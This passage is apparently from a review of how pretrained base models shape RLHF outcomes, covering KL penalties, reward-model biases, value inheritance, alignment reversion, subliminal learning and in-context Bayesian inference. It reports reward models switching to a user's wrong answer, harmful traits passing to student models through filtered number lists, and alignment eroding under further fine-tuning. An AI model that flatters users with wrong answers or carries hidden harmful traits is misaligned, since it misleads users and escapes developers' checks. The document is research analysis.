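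Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, −log π(y|x), which makes the optimum proportional to exp(r) alone. When applied directly to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it produced unreadable text, because nearly all possible strings are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to score them. The working version therefore applies the new term only to answers that have reasonably high probability under the reference model and keeps the old penalty for the rest. This means it still relies on the reference model, whose bias it was designed to remove, to tell language from noise. It reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

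Matching people's preferences is also not always the aim. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and would want to know what share of customers prefers each. But if 27 per cent of people prefer a wrong answer to a sum, a model that gives that answer 27 per cent of the time is simply less accurate.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

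If the optimum only reweights the reference model's answers, reinforcement learning might add no abilities that the base model lacked. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer without a reward model.

If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula implies that the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β) on every question, while the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to right answers.

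*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. The trained models were well ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The base model also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes models more reliably find solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of questions they can solve.

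A model can improve on average and still lose coverage. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance on each of two questions, and training raises one to 80 per cent and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but pass@128 falls from 99.9 to 50. The optimal policy never loses coverage this way, because it raises the chance of success on every question that the reference model can solve. The loss therefore comes from how training approximates the optimum, and the prior alone does not require it.

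In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Their main test was AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64 per cent of the time. They had another language model check the reasoning, and counted a correct answer only if the reasoning was also correct. The trained model then led the base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, though it showed no improvement on Minerva.

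Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it cannot fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in pass@32 after reinforcement learning to the fine-tuning that usually precedes it. They pretrained a model with a billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning directly to copies saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from about 2 to 18 per cent. It also raised the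 share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The 18 per cent figure excludes some runs from the earliest copies that failed to improve.

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models were not fine-tuned before reinforcement learning either. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, when many of Yue and colleagues' base models had not yet caught up. For a designer, Bansal and colleagues' more useful result may be that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data increased the later gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

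Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it has only used separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to apply one to the output of another. *Select and Improve* (2026) found this gain only when fine-tuning had already included some two-part problems. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both.

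Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first one. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of the operations in sequence and trained every copy with GRPO. The table shows the share of new sequences that each model got right on one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

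| Examples of sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.48 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.87 |

With no examples, two of the models never improved, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer is wrong. Gemma did improve, apparently because it could already solve a few of the problems occasionally. Qu found that before training it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each.

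Reweighting individual steps can also produce what looks like a new ability. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 90 per cent brings that to about one in three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes problems newly solvable in this way. Whether this adds an ability or strengthens an old one is partly a matter of definition, since the base model already gave the full solution a small probability.

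Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how few of a base model's token choices need to change to get most of the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4 per cent. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised it to 13.2 per cent. Exaggerating the base model's existing preferences gave no gain on these problems, so the reweighting has to be selective.

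The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. Mixing can therefore keep nearly all of the trained model's gain in accuracy without its loss of coverage, though each attempt takes more compute because both models run at every step.

### Resetting the reference model or dropping the penalty

Some developers reset the reference model during training to a recent copy of the model being trained. If each stage reached its optimum, it would add r/β to the log-odds. In the example with β = 1, B's share would go from 10 per cent to 23, 45, 69 and 86 over four stages. Two stages at β = 1 give the same result as one at β = 0.5. In Bayesian terms, resetting counts the same evidence again. The original 90 to 10 preference remains in the sum, but the growing reward term eventually outweighs it.

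*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving through eight successive runs. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank. NVIDIA restored progress by resetting the reference model and the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. It reports overall average pass@1 gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. NVIDIA also changed the training data, the rewards and the number of answers per question between runs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of resetting.

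The penalty in those runs was tiny, with β = 0.0001. For a reward of 0 or 1, the exact optimum at that β would multiply the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^10,000, which would overwhelm almost any preference in that model. If such a small penalty helps, it must work by changing the path training takes.

Dropping the penalty removes the reference model from the objective, so any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal. Korbak and colleagues point out that if a single answer scores highest, the optimal policy repeats it every time, and that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. Training still starts from the reference model's weights, which determine which answers the model tries first.

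Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the penalty preserves variety. NVIDIA found that it did. It suggests that arguments for dropping the penalty apply mainly to base models, whereas NVIDIA started from a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning. Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms without a penalty. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply, the opposite of what one would expect from a term that holds the model close to a more varied one.

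A designer can also limit how far the model departs from the reference model without an explicit penalty, by stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this as an implicit penalty and notes that PPO, a common training algorithm, has another because it limits how far each update can move the policy. It reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early, but that the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold for either implicit form.

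## What reward models and fine-tuned models keep from their base model

The penalty in RLHF keeps the trained model close to a reference model, but a base model can also influence the reward. When developers turn a language model into a reward model, they usually replace the final layer, which produces next-word probabilities, with one that produces a single score. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, and the model's other weights start at their values from earlier training.

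To find out how much a reward model's scores still reflect its base model, researchers train reward models from two different base models on the same comparisons. Because the starting point is a whole network rather than a single number, they pick a measurable trait, such as how highly a model scores a certain kind of word. They then check how much of the original difference in that trait remains after training.

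### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues study reward models using exhaustive token search. They take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens by score. In a 2025 study, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

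Their 2026 study tested whether this was a general difference in values. They took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and varied the adjectives, endings and ways of asking for a single word. Each answer needs a separate run of the model, so for these prompts they scored only words from two psychology dictionaries. One of the dictionaries lists agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

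When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, whereas a model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would have ranked them high both times. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

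Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to Gemma-based models, as both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences appeared for the worst thing as well as the best, so they may reflect how the models score those words in general rather than how they value what the words describe. Only words about care showed the full reversal between best and worst.

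Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of model family from that of size.

### The same preference in the pretrained models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern, including the reversal when the prompts asked for the worst thing. It appeared both in the versions that had only been pretrained and in the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had also trained to follow requests.

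They then searched the whole vocabulary for the words that most distinguish the two families. Run backwards, the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)}+C(x)$$

Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, even if nobody trained one from the other. In practice, very rare tokens dominate this ratio. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

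$$\tfrac12\,(\pi_1+\pi_2)\,(\log\pi_2-\log\pi_1)$$

The meaningless token now scores about 0.000003, while a word whose probability rises from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.44. In a test on a copy of Gemma fine-tuned to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", the measure ranked those ten words highest.

For the change from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap almost always grew with model size. This may partly be because larger models concentrate more of their probability on a single answer, which raises that answer's score on this measure.

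### Training on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 32, a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix needs 192,000 trained numbers instead of 9 million.

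On Skywork, a data set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". The rankings levelled off about a third of the way through training, after roughly 51,000 comparisons at 16 per step, which is less than one pass through the data set. The rest of training did not close the remaining gap.

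A likely reason is that preference data consist mostly of full answers to ordinary requests. Raters seldom have to choose between love and freedom, so the model's preference between the two still comes from the base model's weights. Adding more of the same data would then help only slowly, because little of it bears on that choice.

Christian and colleagues drew 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, Unified Feedback, to vary the amount of data. The amount affected the results, but the source of the data mattered little. They conclude that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That figure applies to one pair of base models and one dimension of value.

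This pattern did not hold for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow with the Skywork data and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

The gap was also large in a pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group kept the base model's original output layer and added a term to the training objective to preserve the model's ability to write text. Either choice could protect the base model's preferences, so this pair does not show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to close the gap under ordinary training.

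Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only small models, studied very short answers and examined few dimensions of value. In their 2025 study, answers of two and nine tokens followed the same pattern as single tokens, which partly answers the concern about length. Using LoRA is a further limit because it leaves the original weights in place and restricts the correction. Training all the weights might have closed the gap with fewer comparisons.

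A reward model is supposed to predict what the people who made the comparisons would prefer. If two models learn from the same people and still rank love and freedom in opposite orders, at least one of them predicts those people's preferences incorrectly. The inherited preference can therefore be an error, even though no answer to "the greatest thing ever" is correct in itself.

### Biases shared by many reward models

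Other traits of reward models do have right answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known faults. Three came from one developer, Skywork, and shared a training procedure but not a base model. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a Llama base like one of the Skywork models. Two of the tests allow a rough comparison between the effect of the base and the effect of the training:

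| Reward model | Base model | Calibration | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama, 8B | 0.35 | 31% |
| Skywork | Qwen, 8B | 0.18 | 24% |
| Skywork | Qwen, 0.6B | 0.07 | 43% |
| Allen Institute | Llama, 8B | 0.27 | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 0.00 | 63% |

Calibration here is the correlation between the confidence label that a reward model scores highest ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether it can pick the right answer. The last column shows how often the model switches to a wrong answer because the user suggested it, counting only questions it gets right without a suggestion.

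The two Llama-based models, which come from different developers, are closer to each other in calibration than Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models are. The Skywork models are closer in agreement with a wrong user, differing by 7 percentage points, while the Llama-based models differ by 27. This suggests that the base model matters more for calibration and the training matters more for agreement with a wrong user. The evidence is limited because there is only one model for each combination of base model and training, and Fein and colleagues do not trace these faults to the base models.

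Post-training can reverse a reward model's preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues had the reward models score wrong answers to school mathematics problems, along with correct answers in a short version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

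All five models penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models' scores also varied slightly with which language model's style the text resembled. The correlations between score and style averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models ranked text from their own base model's family slightly higher.

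Some of these faults can be removed without any further training. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of each activation h that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Deleting the direction associated with each bias reduced the biases about length, doubt and an answer's position in a list, while average accuracy on a standard test stayed within one percentage point of 70%. The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because that direction also carries useful information about which answers are right. A developer may therefore be able to delete some unwanted traits easily but have no simple way to delete others.

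### Value trade-offs during RLHF

A reward model only scores answers, so it remains to ask whether the base model also persists in the model that writes them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed this through training. In their test, someone has baked a cake that a friend privately rates at one to five stars, and the language model picks what the friend would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". A model from psychology explains each choice by three weights:

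$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first weight is on conveying the true rating, the second on making the baker feel good, and the third on appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. A phrase is more probable when its total utility U is higher, so Murthy and colleagues could estimate the weights from a language model's choices.

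They trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned), two sets of comparisons and two training methods, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Across both data sets and both methods, the Qwen models kept a higher weight on information than the Llama models and a lower one on appearances. As expected, training on comparisons about harmlessness led to more weight on the baker's feelings. But each model changed in its own way, and the two families did not converge. This resembles the early narrowing and levelling off in Christian and colleagues' reward models.

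The exception was a fourth quantity, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. It ended near 0.7 in all four PPO runs, whichever model they started from. With DPO, Qwen went almost to 1, which means full weight on honesty, and Llama stayed lower. PPO can therefore erase at least one difference between base models. The PPO runs took their rewards from ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and was one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, so some of the convergence may be towards Llama 3's preferences rather than those of the people who made the comparisons.

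Each run made only one pass through the preference data. Both starting models had already received instruction training from their own developers, so what persisted includes the effects of that training as well as of pretraining.

### Cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning by training two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's. They used three random seeds for each pairing of model and data, which gave twelve fine-tuned models, and measured 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" looks better than one with a "10% mortality rate". Each bias score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a model's answers to prompts with and without the biasing element.

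Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the biases came from the base model or the instruction data by comparing models' bias scores. The scores were more similar between models with the same base than between models with the same instruction data. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by base scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03, and at random 0.01. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, so LoRA does not explain it.

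Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. It was the stronger of the two influences they compared, but its score of 0.10 is low. Models with different bases were on average only 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, and models with different instruction data were 4 per cent further apart than models with the same data. Much of the variation must come from random seeds, measurement noise and combinations of causes. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here includes those differences as well as the training text.

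Most of the base models hardly showed the biases, so the biases did not simply carry over from them. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible, OLMo went from 0.04 before instruction training to −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data shifted in the same direction as the original fine-tuned model with the same base. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to fine-tuning, although nobody could have predicted that response from the model's earlier scores.

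A score near zero can also mean that a base model isn't answering the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions about values to several base models. On every set of questions, every model picked the first option most often, so the answers reveal very little about values. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of words directly.

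### Reversion after further fine-tuning

Even when fine-tuning changes a trait, later training may undo the change. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity" and tests it in two ways.

In the first test they fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training loss was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three data sets. With Llama 2 7B and a general instruction data set, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy learned from the first and 0.235 when the first learned from the third. Some other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies' answers may also be easier to predict,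 which would lower the loss without any pull towards the pretrained model.

The second test is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which were safe answers or positive film reviews. They then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The copies that had seen more good examples started better but deteriorated faster, and ended up worse than the others. If the effects of the good examples had simply accumulated, those copies should have stayed ahead. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

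Ji and colleagues' explanation compares data sets to springs connected in series. When a force stretches such a chain, the stiff springs lengthen less than the loose ones. In their theory, the size of a data set plays the part of stiffness, so a small amount of new training disturbs what the model learned from a small alignment set far more than what it learned in pretraining:

$$\text{size of data set}\times\text{change in fit to it}\approx\text{constant}$$

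The theory assumes that a model fits all its data pooled together, with each dataset weighted by its size. This amounts to the formula κ/(κ+n), with the pretraining data as κ. Taken literally, the theory predicts too much persistence. Ten thousand examples contain a few million tokens, about a millionth of the 3 trillion on which one of the test models was pretrained, yet training on them clearly changed how the models behaved. Later data must have far more influence per token than the theory allows. The experiments on reversion do not depend on the theory.

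*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and finds that the examples most likely to trigger a reversion are those whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's own predictions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model fine-tuned on only those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026) of the published paper, students of a harmful teacher also began to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.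 The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1.

A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters when the teacher is a slightly fine-tuned copy. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

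$$d\cdot(\eta J^{\top}Jd)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, the outputs would not differ by Jd, so this guarantee would not hold. The argument also does not apply when the teacher has the student's exact weights and differs only in its instructions, as in most of the later experiments.

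Those experiments show that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained open models on 10,000 lists of numbers and varied the rank of the LoRA correction. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 50 per cent at rank 32 but only 10 per cent at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. When a student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's usual system prompt was tested without it, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

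Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. This is convincing for the open models they tested, but they could not check the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much the probability of every alternative rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The gains clustered among related traits in all the settings they tested, including with Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found no effect on the model's answers.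 Measuring probabilities can detect shifts too small to change what a model writes.

Zhao and Zhong always started teacher and student from the same weights, so they did not test transfer between different models. When the two share starting weights, the base model both allows the trait to transfer and influences what it becomes.

### What developers chose and what they inherited

Developers who build on Llama usually choose it for its performance, licence or size. They also get its preference for agency words, even if no one wanted it or knew about it. Christian and colleagues argue that choosing a base model therefore means choosing values as well as performance. The choice does affect the resulting model's values, but it was not a deliberate choice of values until someone had measured the difference.

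Designers can also choose a starting point deliberately, by selecting pretraining data for its effect on behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four versions of a model whose pretraining data differed in how they discussed AI. All four then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The versions pretrained on more positive discussion of AI remained better aligned than the baseline. The identical post-training makes this the closest of these studies to a direct test of pretraining data, since the comparisons of Llama with Gemma or Qwen change everything about the base model at once.

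A developer's decision can also have unintended effects. The developers who curated their data against long answers unintentionally penalised long correct ones. A developer who trains on another model's text may filter its content carefully and still pass on one of that model's traits through the numbers.

Some developers also write down principles for a model to follow. These influence the weights only through the examples and rewards that people or other models derive from them. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, introduced in 2022, a language model uses such principles to compare answers. The developer chooses the principles, but the judging model may interpret them in ways that come from its own base model.

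### How much post-training is enough

In several of these results, post-training overrode the base model. About 100,000 comparisons substantially reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama, PPO brought four models to the same balance of honesty and kindness, and curated data reversed a preference for long answers. But the Qwen-based reward model kept its gap after 106,000 comparisons, and the four versions in *Alignment Pretraining* still differed after millions of examples.

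The content of the data may explain this pattern, but the amount cannot. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, largely set them. Training on widely used preference data then hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values. Preference training overrode the earlier stances when the researchers built comparisons in which the two answers differed clearly in values.

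If only 1 per cent of 100,000 comparisons involve answers that differ on some value, the data contain 1,000 observations about it. A designer who wants to change that value would do better to write 10,000 comparisons about it than to collect another 100,000 of the usual kind. This would explain why developers could reverse the length preference, which they had targeted, but not the preferences about love and freedom, which nobody had targeted. It would also mean that traits no one has thought to measure are the most likely to persist.

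This evidence supports only the claim that well-aimed post-training can change a trait as measured at the end of training. Ji and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the change will always survive further fine-tuning. Neither *Value Drifts* nor Christian and colleagues' experiments with 106,000 comparisons show whether the base model's preference would return after further training on other data.

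## Priors that a trained network brings to new data in its prompt

Once training ends, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but users can still give it new data in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists a dozen sentences, with "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each pleasant remark, and ends with a new complaint. The language model answers "bar", although nothing in its training text linked that word to complaints. In this process, called in-context learning, the network predicts from examples in its input without any change to its weights. What it learned in training acts as a prior for those examples.

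### When in-context learning approximates Bayes' rule

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. If the training text comes from many sources, the best possible predictor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each source given the text so far, with the source's share of the training data as its prior. It then weights each source's prediction by that probability.

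Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn this into a formula for how well a model predicts after n examples of a task. In the simplest case, the task has a prior ρ and gives each example a probability P₊, while the alternative gives each example P₋. The probability of the next example is then

$$\frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,n+1}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,n+1}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,n}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,n}}$$

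With ρ = 0.01, P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.2, this value is 0.21 before any examples, 0.44 after three and 0.79 after six. Reducing ρ to 0.0001 delays the rise by about three examples but does not lower the level eventually reached.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models they had trained on equal shares of text from five artificial sources. The priors that best fitted the models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, as the Bayesian account predicts. When fitted to only the first 5 per cent of each learning curve, the formula predicted the rest better than three rivals. It fitted whole curves slightly worse than the rivals, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule.

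### Prior-data fitted networks

The designer of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) writes its prior as a program that generates synthetic datasets, whereas nobody writes down a language model's prior. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others.

At each training step, the program draws a random process that could produce a table, such as a chain of causes and effects with some noise. It generates rows from this process and hides some of their labels. The network takes in the labelled rows and gives probabilities for the hidden labels, and the program adjusts the weights to make the true labels more probable. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. To use the trained network, someone enters a real table with its known labels and the rows to be predicted. The network predicts the missing labels in a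 single pass, with no further training.

A coin shows why this training leads to Bayesian answers. Suppose the generator picks each coin's rate of heads evenly between 0 and 1, and the network's input is two flips, both heads. Among all simulated coins that start with two heads, the third flip is heads three quarters of the time, so training moves the network's answer towards 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a uniform prior, which has a κ of 2. In general, training aims at

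$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi$$

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of every process φ that the generator can produce, weighted by the posterior probability of φ given the table D. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves that no prediction rule has a better expected log score on tables drawn from the generator.

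The designers of TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, chose different generators. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), both generators use causal models and random neural networks, and TabICL's also uses tree-like rules.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, trained PFNs on tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian answer with a much slower sampling method. The two answers were nearly the same. They differed most at table sizes that were rare in training (small tables for one network, large ones for another). In larger PFNs, where no exact answer is available, separately trained copies still disagreed somewhat no matter how much synthetic data they were trained on, and averaging several copies improved predictions.

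### Tables the generator could not have produced

Nagler shows that when no process in the generator's range matches the real one, an exact Bayesian predictor will, under certain conditions, converge on the closest process in that range as rows accumulate, with closeness measured by KL divergence. Similarly, if the true response rate is above one half, the drug analyst who ruled out such rates cannot reach it, however much data comes in.

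A PFN only approximates that predictor, so it can do better or worse. *Position* (2025) notes that PFNs sometimes generalise beyond their prior but can also approximate poorly within it.

Nagler divides a PFN's error into variance, which depends on the rows that happen to be in the table, and bias, which remains after averaging over possible tables. In a network like TabPFN, each row's influence shrinks as the table grows, so the variance disappears whatever the weights are. The bias can disappear only if the network eventually relies on rows close to the one it is predicting, and TabPFN's architecture always gives distant rows some influence.

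To check this, Nagler simulated 500 tables in which the probability of a "yes" followed a sine wave in the sum of five inputs. The then-current TabPFN had trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows. Its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each test case (the paper's rule selects 60 from a table of 10,000), the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher. Some of the remaining bias could therefore be removed without changing the prior or retraining the network.

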